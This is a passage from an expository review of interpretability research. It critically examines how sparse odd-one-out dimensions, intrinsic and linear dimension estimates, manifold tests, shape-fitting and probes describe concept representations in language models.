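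An optimiser then adjusts all the vectors to minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{triplets}} \log P(\text{the choice actually made}) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\text{objects}} \lVert x \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of an object's numbers. (Du and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. Minimising it in that form would make the observed choices as improbable as possible. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, give the correct sign.) The first term is the cross-entropy loss. In the example it is 0.09 if the model picked car and 3.1 if it picked dog, so a surprising choice pulls hard on the vectors. The second term is the L1 penalty, which makes every unit of every coordinate cost the same. Du and colleagues chose its weight $\lambda$ by cross-validation and arrived at 0.004 for GPT-3.5 and 0.0035 for Gemini.

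The L1 penalty reduces the number of dimensions as well as pushing individual values towards zero. Suppose the fit has split one property over two dimensions, so that every object's values on them are in the ratio 3 to 4. An object with the values 3 and 4 could have a single value of 5 instead, and all the dot products would stay the same, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Merging the dimensions lowers that object's L1 penalty from 7 to 5, so the fit favours it, whereas a penalty on squares would be 25 either way. Zheng and colleagues think this is why surplus dimensions shrink to almost nothing during the fit.

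After optimisation, Du and colleagues delete every dimension on which no object's weight reaches 0.1. They sort the remaining dimensions by total weight and keep only one of any two that correlate above 0.4.

### What the 66 dimensions predict

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
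| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions per object that give 95–99% of full performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Prediction accuracy has a ceiling because models and people don't always give the same answer to the same triplet, and no method could predict that inconsistency. The researchers estimated the ceiling for the models by repeating 1,000 triplets between 14 and 25 times each and measuring how consistent the choices were.

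Du and colleagues report that the dimensions reach 87% of the ceiling for GPT-3.5 and 86% for Gemini. These figures slightly overstate the fit, because random guessing already gets 33.3% right. With chance subtracted from both the score and the ceiling, the dimensions capture about 74% of what is predictable in either model's choices, and 91% for people. That is still a good result for so few numbers per object. On a separate set of 48 objects for which the models had judged every possible triplet, similarities computed from the dimensions correlated with the measured ones at 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and 0.85 for Gemini.

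The low ceilings are odd, though, because both models ran at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model should give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time. This is a guess, but a bias toward certain positions could explain the inconsistency if the order of the three objects changed between repeats.

Du and colleagues kept the top 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 found in an earlier study of the human judgements. Prediction had levelled off at about 60 dimensions, so this did little harm. But because 66 was chosen to match, the equal counts are not evidence that models and people use the same number of dimensions.

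To find out whether the dimensions depend on the random starting values, the researchers fitted each set of judgements 20 more times. For each of the 66 dimensions, they found the best-correlated dimension in every refit and averaged the 20 correlations. For GPT-3.5, all 66 averages were above 0.51 and 37 were above 0.90. Gemini's dimensions were less reliable, with 31 averages above 0.80 and a lowest average of 0.22.

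All the refits used the same 4.7 million answers, so these scores measure how reliably the optimiser reaches the same solution. Refitting to a fresh set of answers, or to answers from the same triplets with a differently worded prompt, would also have tested the stability of the model's judgements. Stability across contexts and across models would need separate tests.

### Naming the dimensions

Ten of the study's authors described in one or two words what the 12 highest-scoring objects on each dimension had in common. The lead authors then settled on a label. GPT-3.5's dimensions include "weapon-related", "frozen treats/drink" and "livestock-related". Gemini's include "vehicle-related", "wood-related" and "serried/stacked". The researchers judged 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's easy to interpret, compared with 62 of the human ones.

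Du and colleagues also asked a later Gemini model to label the same dimensions from pictures. They judged that its labels closely matched the human ones for about two thirds of GPT-3.5's dimensions but only about a third of the earlier Gemini model's. It labelled the dimension that people had called "serried/stacked" as "round objects/circular shapes", and the one they had called "round/curvature-related" as "obsolete technology". The researchers attribute the mismatches to the labelling model's weakness at abstraction, which may be right, but the disagreement also suggests that a dozen pictures often have more than one thing in common. A label that fits the top 12 objects may also not fit the remaining 1,842, so a stricter test would be to have people use the label to predict the scores of objects they haven't seen.

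Many of the models' dimensions resemble human ones. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlate above 0.4 with some dimension from the human judgements. The clearest difference is in perception, where people have separate dimensions for red, black, white, green and yellow, and neither model has any of these. Their absence is unsurprising in GPT-3.5, which was given no pictures, but more surprising in Gemini, which was given them.

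The researchers also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The models had not judged these photographs, so the researchers used CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, to estimate each photograph's position on the dimensions. In one of the two analyses, GPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. This shows that the dimensions are useful for describing brain activity, but it is not evidence that the activations of GPT-3.5 or Gemini resemble brain activity, because CLIP supplied the information about every photograph.

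### The same method on later models

Du and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 2,171 triplets because of the cost, and found that its choices still differed notably from people's. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used newer models but addressed a different question. It collected 5.5 million judgements from Llama 3.1 and 7.1 million from Qwen2-VL, which takes video. The items were 2,180 short videos chosen to evoke emotions, and Llama received written descriptions of them. SPoSE gave 30 dimensions for each model, and adding more did not improve prediction. A typical video needed only three or four dimensions for Llama and between one and four for Qwen2-VL. The researchers counted a dimension as interpretable if it correlated above 0.1 with any of 48 human rating scales. This is a very low threshold, since a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variance.

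The same study found that Qwen2-VL tended to pick the last of the three items when given a simple prompt. A prompt that interleaved text and videos removed this bias. Du and colleagues had assumed in the object study that the prompt's wording would have a negligible effect on their conclusions. The bias in Qwen2-VL shows that this assumption needs checking for each model.

In October 2026 the group returned to objects. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested three Qwen3-VL models with about 4 to 30 billion parameters on human odd-one-out choices. The models did worse than people, so the researchers fine-tuned them on written explanations built from the 66 human dimensions. The fine-tuned models predicted between 56.2% and 57.0% of held-out human choices, compared with 64.1% for the human dimensions in the earlier study. But because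 the dimensions here came from people, the experiment doesn't test whether a newer model's own choices would produce a similar set. Neither of these studies repeats the original experiment on a newer model.

### How much of the structure the method supplies

The predicted judgements depend only on the dot products between vectors, which don't change when all the vectors rotate together. Rotating the earlier example by 45 degrees moves dog to (1.41, 1.41), cat to (1.06, 1.06) and car to (−1.41, 1.41). The dot products are still 3, 0 and 0, and car is still the odd one out with a probability of 91%, but no coordinate is zero any more and one is negative.

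So no number of judgements could be evidence for the first set of coordinates over the second. SPoSE selects the first because it doesn't allow negative values, and because the L1 penalty is 5.5 for the first set and 7.8 for the second. The dimensions are therefore positive by assumption, and their sparsity, like that of a sparse autoencoder's code, results largely from the penalty. Du and colleagues list sparsity and positivity as the method's two theoretical assumptions.

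The result is still meaningful, because a sparse, positive description could have predicted the choices badly, and it predicted them rather well. A natural next step would be to fit the same judgements without the penalty and the positivity constraint, to see how much the two reduce accuracy. The difference between models and people is also informative. People needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object and GPT-3.5 needed 3 to 8, and the penalty alone doesn't explain that, because the penalty weight for people, 0.00385, lies between those for the two models.

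The number of dimensions depends on the method and the amount of data. Zheng and colleagues found 49 dimensions using 1.45 million human judgements, and the later count of 66 used 4.7 million. Muttenthaler and colleagues criticise SPoSE for using an arbitrary cut-off to decide which dimensions to keep. Their alternative, VICE, estimates how uncertain each value is and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects are reliably above zero on it. On about 1.5 million human judgements, SPoSE kept 52 dimensions on average and VICE kept 44, although they predicted choices about equally well (63.7% and 63.8%). VICE's dimensions were also more reproducible, with 87% recurring in other refits at an average correlation above 0.8, compared with 81% for SPoSE.

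The number of SPoSE dimensions does not measure linear dimension, because SPoSE lets its dimensions correlate. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) applied PCA to the published human vectors for 128 concepts and found that 30 components accounted for at least 95% of the variance.

Du and colleagues ran one control for artefacts. They gave each object a random vector of 1,000 numbers, generated 4.7 million choices from the distances between these vectors, and fitted SPoSE as before. The resulting dimensions had no recognisable themes, which is good evidence that the themes found earlier come from the judgements and not from SPoSE itself. The control does not settle the question of sparsity, and it is easy to pass because random vectors contain no categories. Fitting SPoSE to choices generated from word co-occurrence counts, or from the definitions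 that GPT-3.5 received, would show how much of the structure was already in the text.

### From judgements to hidden layers

The researchers didn't examine the hidden layers of GPT-3.5 or Gemini, mainly because the companies that own such models don't release them and the models are too large to study easily. They also argue that methods based on individual neurons become less effective as models grow, and that psychologists have long inferred mental representations from behaviour. In the emotion study, Du and colleagues add that even with an open model, it isn't obvious which layer to examine.

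These are good reasons to study behaviour, but they don't justify conclusions about activations. The model's choice is the output of the whole network, after attention has mixed information about all three objects. Any process that sorts objects by category and then compares the categories would give much the same choices, whether or not some layer holds a sparse, 66-dimensional map. A SPoSE dimension is a column of 1,854 numbers, one per object, not a direction in activation space. Finding a matching direction in some layer would take a separate experiment.

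Du and colleagues could partly check the similarity judgements of open models against their activations. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judge the triplets formed by the 48 test objects. They also fed it the description of each object, averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between the averages. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55, so they share about 30% of their variance. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the rest, because each pair of objects appeared in roughly 240 trials. The correlation for Qwen2-VL was only 0.38, but its activations came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language layers.

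Du and colleagues also fitted SPoSE to choices generated directly from the activations of open models. Its vectors, which have at most 100 dimensions, predicted these choices about 90% as well as the original activations did. So a compact description can preserve much of the similarity order in a model's layer. This information is coarse, however, because each choice only shows which of three objects lies furthest from the others, and each object is reduced to one average vector.

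*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between behaviour and hidden layers on a much larger scale, with 5,000 nouns and eight open models, including the same Llama 3.1. For each noun, each model was given 313 lists of up to 16 other nouns and picked the two most related words from each list. The researchers then compared the similarities implied by these choices with those between the activations at each layer. The average correlation was 0.43, but it was only 0.18 when the models instead produced five free associations for each noun. Compressing the forced-choice data to 100 dimensions made little difference.

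How well the activations match the forced choices also depends on the layer and context. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network when the noun appeared in a short question or task prompt, and about 72% of the way through when activations were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. Du and colleagues used the last layer, so they may have understated how well Llama's choices reflect its activations. But a better layer would probably not eliminate the gap, since even the best combination of model and prompt averaged only 0.55 across its layers.

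The hidden layers of the other seven models predicted a model's activations much better than the model's own choices did, with a correlation of 0.74. Schiekiera and colleagues also used those other models and two older sets of word vectors to predict similarities between held-out words. These predictors explained 57% of the variance, and adding the model's own forced choices raised this by about two percentage points.

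## Measured dimension and compression of hidden layers

When a model's weights are public, researchers can study its geometry directly instead of inferring it from the model's choices. They can run thousands of texts through the model, keep one activation per text at each layer, and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of points. Published estimates for similar models range from around ten to a thousand or more, mostly because the studies measured different kinds of dimension.

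### Linear dimension

The linear dimension of a cloud is usually the number of principal components needed to account for a chosen share of its variance. This number depends heavily on the share chosen. Suppose 98% of the variance lies in 10 directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, and noise spreads the other 2% evenly over the remaining 4,086. Accounting for 90% of the variance takes at most 10 components, but accounting for 99% takes about 2,050, because half of the noise directions must be included.

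The number of texts also limits the linear dimension that can be measured. With 500 texts, the measured dimension can't exceed 499, just as the averages for seven weekdays always fit in six dimensions.

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used the 90% cutoff in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They fed up to 20,000 scientific abstracts from each of six fields, including physics, mathematics and statistics, to 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Often, fewer than 10% of the possible components accounted for 90% of the variance.

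For a model with 4,096 dimensions, 10% is about 410 components, which is a small fraction of the space but far more than a handful of interpretable coordinates. Saglam and colleagues also note that the remaining components may hold finer content, such as whether a physics abstract is about fluid dynamics. The percentage also doesn't show that physics has a compact region of its own. That would require physics abstracts to need clearly fewer components than an equally large mixture of abstracts from all six fields.

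The same study has better evidence that the fields occupy different regions. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, the researchers looked for a flat boundary that separated all the abstracts in one field from all those in the other. They found one for every pair in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but none in the smallest GPT-2, where the boundaries they fitted still classified 97% of abstracts correctly on average.

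Some of the larger models' advantage has nothing to do with meaning. Even if the labels are random, a perfect flat boundary exists about half the time when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which for Llama is about 8,200 points. Perfect separation of 40,000 abstracts is therefore strong evidence, and perfect separation of 8,000 is almost none. (Saglam and colleagues left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because of this problem.)

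### Intrinsic dimension

PCA overcounts the dimensions of a curved shape, such as the weekday circle. The most common alternative, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$.

In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. If points are spread evenly in the neighbourhood, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second nearest. The chance that it lies in the inner part, within $1/m$ of the radius, is therefore $m^{-d}$:

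$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-d}.$$

On a curve, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half the time. On a surface this happens a quarter of the time, and in 20 dimensions about once in a million. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio averages $1/d$, so with $n$ points the estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \log (r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

In 20 dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is typically only about 5% further away than the nearest, so the estimate depends on small differences in distance.

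Noise tends to raise the estimate, especially at small scales. A piece of string looks one-dimensional from across the room but three-dimensional up close, where its thickness is visible. TwoNN is sensitive to this noise because it uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* therefore uses a generalisation of TwoNN that compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, with $k$ chosen by eye at a value where the estimate levels off. If $k$ is too large, the neighbourhood includes bends in the shape, which also distort the estimate.

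Small samples tend to make estimates of high dimensions too low. With $n$ texts in $d$ dimensions, the typical distance to a neighbour shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, so in 20 dimensions ten times as many texts bring neighbours 11% closer. Neighbourhoods therefore stay wide, and many reach the edge of the cloud of points.

The formula also gives an estimate for any cloud of points. If half of the points lie on a line and the other half fill 50 dimensions, the average logarithm is about $(1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.51$ and the estimate is about 2, which isn't the dimension of either half.

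### The rise in the middle layers

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* reports that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises to a distinct peak and then falls, rather than shrinking at every layer. The researchers studied five models with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions each, measuring the activation of the last token in random 20-token passages, 10,000 at a time. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten at every layer. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five also had a second, usually smaller peak near the final layer.

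Some rise is unavoidable with this design, because the last token's vector starts without any information about the other 19 tokens. But the dimension stayed low in every layer on shuffled text, even though attention can bring in just as many words from a shuffled passage. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia's published checkpoints the peak sharpened as training went on. So the peak seems to reflect something the models learn to do with coherent text. Passages that are nearest neighbours at the peak are often far apart at the input, which suggests that these layers regroup texts by something other than surface features.

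Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found the same rise and fall in six smaller models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimate peaked between 19 and 22 in all of them, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. A second estimator gave peaks between 23 and 30. Small sample sizes may account for part of the agreement across models. Each layer's estimate used only about 1,800 activations, taken from every position in the sampled passages, and the effective sample is even smaller because neighbouring positions share most of their context.

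Linear dimension follows a less regular pattern. In the layers Saglam and colleagues examined, the Llama models were most compact in the middle, while the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, the smaller Gemma 2, and GPT-2 were most compact early on. Neither measure shows steady compression from input to output.

### What each dimension responds to

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured both dimensions on the same activations in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots, such as nationality, job, colour and animal, each with its own list of 50 words. In one version they filled every slot independently, which makes 12 free choices per sentence. In the others they tied neighbouring slots in twos, threes or fours, which leaves six, four or three free choices, but each word still occurs equally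 often.

Both dimensions increased with the number of free choices, but the intrinsic dimension was not a count of them. Going from three to 12 choices raised it by about 25, perhaps because 50 animals differ from one another in more than one way. The estimate is only good for ranking sets of sentences by complexity.

Across Pythia models of different sizes, intrinsic dimension stayed on the order of ten, while linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the model and reached the order of a thousand. The researchers conclude that representations spread over many linear dimensions but lie on a shape with few degrees of freedom. However, they used a 99% cutoff, which can produce this growth in linear dimension, as the noise example above shows. If a small part of the variance spreads across all the available dimensions, a wider model will have a higher count even if everything useful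 stays in the same few directions.

When the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence, intrinsic dimension collapsed and linear dimension rose. In most of the models, linear dimension closely followed the size of the sentence file after compression with gzip, a program that shortens repeated strings without using their meaning. Intrinsic dimension did not follow it. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues take this to mean that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension its meaning.

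The timing supports them, since the collapse on shuffled text first appeared around training step 1,000, just as the models began to improve at language tasks. But the result for linear dimension may have a simpler explanation. The researchers measured the activation at the end of the sentence. A coherent sentence from the template always ends with a job, while a shuffled one can end with a word from any slot, and this extra variety could raise the linear dimension by itself.

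### Whether the points lie on a manifold

Mabrok estimates a dimension and also proposes that the activations at each layer lie on a smooth, connected manifold. The low estimates are consistent with this but can't establish it, because the estimator would also return a low number for many point clouds that aren't manifolds. For example, a sparse code with three active items per point consists of many flat pieces that cross one another, but its estimated dimension can still be three.

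Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, test whether the embeddings around a chosen token lie on a manifold. They first count the tokens within a distance $r$ of that token. On a smooth $d$-dimensional surface the count grows as $r^d$, so a plot of its logarithm against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. If the slope changes significantly, either the neighbourhood isn't a manifold or it bends too sharply for the test.

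The researchers also tested a looser hypothesis, the fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows shapes like the piece of string. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall as the radius grows, as it does from three to one when the radius passes the thickness of the string, but it may never rise.

They applied the tests to the input embeddings of four models.

| | GPT-2 | Llemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
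| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | 32,016 | 32,016 | 50,254 |
| Tokens that fail the manifold test | 68 | 33 | 40 | 54 |
| Median local dimension, small radius | 389 | 4,096 | 48 | 108 |
| Median local dimension, larger radius | 14 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The failures make up between 0.10% and 0.14% of each vocabulary. The significance threshold was 0.001, so about 0.1% of tokens would fail by chance without a correction for multiple testing, but Robinson and colleagues say their p-values include one. Even without it, the smallest p-value in each model is so low that chance would produce one like it no more than about 1% of the time. So at least some of the failures are real, and a single one is enough to show that the whole set isn't a smooth manifold of the kind the test assumes.

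The local dimensions may matter more in practice. In GPT-2, the small-radius estimate is below 20 for a quarter of the tokens and above 531 for another quarter, so a single dimension for the whole embedding table describes few tokens well.

None of these measurements was made on a hidden layer. Mabrok accepts the result for input embeddings but holds that the later layers organise the activations into a manifold. Robinson and colleagues argue that the irregularities will usually survive, and prove that under certain conditions on dimension and context length, almost any transformer carries them through to its output. But a trained transformer isn't chosen at random, and two of the four models meet the conditions only with the larger-radius estimates. Running the same test on hidden activations could settle the disagreement directly.

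### Comparing candidate shapes

A dimension estimate of one can't distinguish a line from a circle. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) distinguish such shapes by starting from a list of possible ones and scoring how well each fits.

Every shape predicts how far apart two labelled items should be. For dates, the researchers number the year from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, which gives these predictions:

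| Shape | 1 January to 2 July | 1 January to 31 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 | 0 |
| Separate clusters | 1 | 1 |

The method then looks for a matrix $W$ that projects the activations $x_i$ into three dimensions so that the distances between them match the predicted distances $d_{ij}$. It scores the match on examples that it did not use to find $W$, by a quantity called stress:

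$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \left( \lVert W x_i - W x_j \rVert - d_{ij} \right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

Zero is a perfect fit, and the shape with the lowest stress wins.

Tiblias and colleagues gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families short stories about three people and a question such as who was born first. The activations for calendar dates fitted a circle best in nearly every model. Those for lengths of time, from a day to four years, fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, so the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a month to several months. The researchers warn that this compression may come from the dataset, because they had spaced their examples logarithmically. When they kept the same stories but asked who was born in a certain season, the activations at the end of the prompt fitted separate clusters better than a circle.

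When labels were assigned randomly, the fit for durations was far worse in all three models tested, so the method doesn't simply find whatever shape it is given. But a good fit only shows that the distances are right in some three-dimensional projection of a space with thousands of dimensions. Other projections of the same activations may fit other shapes, and the researchers suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once.

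The scores of rival shapes also tend to be close. To choose between them, the researchers resampled their data 500 times and tested whether the average ranks differed. Resampling makes a small difference statistically reliable for that dataset, but new prompts might reverse it. The contrast between a circle and clusters is safer than one between, say, a semicircle and a logarithmic semicircle.

### Compression into categories

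Compression can mean using fewer dimensions or merging items into categories, as when "bird" stands for robins, sparrows and penguins. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind in *From Tokens to Thoughts* and concluded that language models compress more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result.

The researchers digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people had rated how good an example of its category each item was. The studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers took vectors for these items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer.

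That is well above chance, although choosing the best layer by the same score inflates the result slightly. The paper's text gives an average of about 0.45 for the input embeddings, but its detailed table lists no language model above 0.29. BERT-large, an older model that processes text in both directions, reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. Even word2vec and GloVe scored about as well as the best layers of modern models, so capturing broad categories like these doesn't require a large language model.

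The models did worse at typicality. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" is closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is. For most models that predict the next token, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. For word2vec it was between 0.35 and 0.44.

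The way Shani and colleagues built the vectors may explain some of this gap. Many modern models split an item into two or more tokens, and the researchers averaged the tokens' vectors. A model that processes text only from left to right computes the first token's activation without using the second, so the average includes a vector for an unfinished word. The researchers found averaging the most consistent of the methods they tried, and they report that tokenisation doesn't correlate with their results. Still, word2vec avoids the problem because it has one vector for a whole word.

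### Whether models really beat human categories

The claim about aggressive compression depends on a score that adds two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |C_c| \log_2 |C_c|}_{\text{complexity}} \; + \; \beta \cdot \underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}.$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of items, $|C_c|$ is the size of cluster $c$, $e_i$ is the vector for item $i$, and $\bar e_c$ is the average vector of cluster $c$. A lower score is better. Shani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.

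Complexity is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. Telling eight items apart takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If they are grouped into two clusters of four, two bits of uncertainty remain inside each cluster, so the complexity is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. With four clusters of two, one bit remains and the complexity is 2 bits. Finer categories increase complexity, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce distortion by at least as much.

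The complexity term depends only on cluster sizes, and the distortion term is the same whether the spread lies along two directions or two thousand, so neither measures dimension.

The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. But k-means works by reducing the same squared distances that make up the distortion term. People's categories have no vectors, so their distortion presumably has to be measured in the model's space too. That would mean comparing a grouping chosen to do well in that space with one that people made without reference to it.

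Suppose, for example, that a model places four animals on a line according to when they are active, with the bat at 0, the owl at 1, the dog at 10 and the robin at 11. K-means puts the bat with the owl and the dog with the robin. Every animal is then 0.5 from the middle of its cluster, so the distortion is 0.25. Sorting them into mammals and birds puts the bat with the dog and the owl with the robin. Every animal is then 5 from the middle, so the distortion is 25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so complexity plus distortion is 1.25 for the K-means clusters and 26 for the human categories, where lower is better. In a space that arranged the animals by ancestry, the human categories could have the lower total by the same margin.

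The complexity term may also put the human categories at a disadvantage. For a given number of clusters, complexity is highest when all the clusters are the same size. Splitting eight items into seven and one gives a complexity of 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. One of the three psychology studies had 552 items in ten categories. If the psychologists chose similar numbers of examples for each category, the complexity is close to the maximum of 3.32 bits because of how they designed the study, whereas k-means can produce uneven clusters, which have lower complexity.

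The lower scores are mostly expected from the procedure, so they are weak evidence that models compress concepts more than people do. A fairer comparison would score the two groupings in a space independent of both, or score one model's clusters in another model's space to see how much of a disadvantage any outside grouping has. One could also use the 66 dimensions from human odd-one-out judgements, which would probably favour the human grouping.

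Shani and colleagues also found no relation between the score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They suggest that efficient compression doesn't make a model more capable. The correlation was −0.20 across 13 models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4.

Other research reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about human categories. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky start from evidence that human category systems are close to optimal compressions, and test language models on colour naming. When models repeatedly learned and passed on artificial, initially random colour-naming systems, the systems became more efficient, as they do with people. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of near-optimal systems found in human languages, while the other models settled on simple ones.

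The two studies differ mainly in what categories are supposed to preserve. Imel and Zaslavsky use the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good category keeps information about an outside variable specified in advance. Shani and colleagues say they had no such variable for their items and used closeness between vectors instead. Human categories can therefore be efficient for communicating about the world and still look inefficient in a model's embedding space.

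Shani and colleagues' findings about training don't depend on this comparison. They examined 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model, between steps 1,000 and 557,000. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then more slowly. Over the following 400,000 steps, the layer with the best agreement moved from about layer 29 to layer 23. Measures of sparsity and linear dimension also changed quickly at first and then slowly.

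The early rise is good evidence that training produces the categories, since the same architecture had almost none of them at step 1,000. The researchers interpret the later shift between layers as a move to more efficient encodings, but this is harder to establish. The categories could become easiest to find at an earlier layer just because the later layers specialise in predicting the next token.

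## Reading concepts, relations and analogies with probes

Dimension estimates describe the shape of a whole cloud of activations, but they can't show at which layer a particular piece of information becomes readable. To find that layer, researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property of the text from the activations of one layer. For example, a probe might predict whether the object named in the text is edible. Training a probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

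Researchers can use such curves to test whether a model represents objects in earlier layers, relations in later ones and analogies later still. One small model shows roughly this order, but larger models and other kinds of relation mostly don't. Some of the order may also come from where in the sentence the researcher reads the activation.

### How a probe works

Most probes are linear. For an activation $h$, the probe computes

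$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and answers "edible" if $s$ is positive. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ from labelled examples. A support vector machine, a common type of probe, looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two groups and penalises examples that fall on the wrong side. If the labels are ratings instead of yes or no, ridge regression fits the same formula to the numbers and penalises large weights.

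An activation in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers, far more than there are training examples, so a probe can fit those examples well without generalizing to new ones. Researchers therefore use cross-validation. With 300 objects and six folds, they train the probe on 250 objects, test it on the other 50, and repeat until every object has been in the test group once.

High accuracy on the test objects shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe may detect from the activation for "apple" that apples are edible, even in a sentence about Isaac Newton, where that fact is irrelevant to what the later layers compute.

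A probe's success also doesn't show that the code is sparse or low-dimensional. Suppose the activations fill all 3,072 dimensions evenly, and a plane that cuts diagonally across every axis separates the edible objects from the rest. With enough examples, a probe will find that plane, even though the activations are neither sparse nor low-dimensional. It finds a single direction because a probe for a yes-or-no property can only return one.

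### Three levels in one design

*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) points out that most probing has targeted single concepts or properties of individual tokens. Bogdan's *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (January 2025) used the same method to probe objects, relations and analogies. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Around March 2025, Bogdan posted a shorter account on the forum LessWrong with results from two more models.

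| Test | Example | Material | Most readable at layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object property | "An apple": edible or not | 300 objects, 20 properties | 2–7 |
| Object and scene | a tractor on a farm | 342 pairs | about 11 |
| Relatedness | "church" and "organ" | 60 pairs | 8–12 |
| Would eat | "A leaf and a deer" | plants or meat with herbivores or carnivores | about 10 |
| Analogy | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 50 analogies | 10–15 |

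The object properties came from a study in which people listed features of everyday things. Accuracy peaked in layers 2–7, declined, and rose again briefly near the output. Bogdan suggests that it did not peak at the input embeddings because the first layers may have to join up words that the tokeniser has split.

For object-scene pairs, people had rated how likely they would be to find the object in the scene, and a ridge regression predicted the average rating from the activation at the object's name. Bogdan kept all pairs with the same object in the same fold so that the probe couldn't learn that an object tends to get low ratings and apply this to the same object in the test set.

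The "would eat" test has the strictest split. Bogdan trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the other way round. A leaf is food for a deer but not for a lion, so a probe that had only learned to label plants as food would get every test item wrong. Bogdan first standardised the activations within each food's examples, to remove any effect of the food that was the same for every animal. Accuracy was still above chance and peaked around layer 10.

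### Why the hard analogies are hard

Bogdan generated the analogies with chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, then reordered each one into several valid and invalid versions. The probe had to distinguish the valid versions from the invalid ones.

An easy invalid version swaps the second and fourth words: "Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree". A probe can reject this without any analogy, since seeds have little to do with chickens. The hard invalid versions swap the third and fourth words instead, which keeps both pairs intact and reverses one of them. For the seed and egg analogy, the versions are:

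| Valid | Hard invalid |
| --- | --- |
| seed, tree; egg, chicken | seed, tree; chicken, egg |
| tree, seed; chicken, egg | tree, seed; egg, chicken |
| egg, chicken; seed, tree | egg, chicken; tree, seed |
| chicken, egg; tree, seed | chicken, egg; seed, tree |

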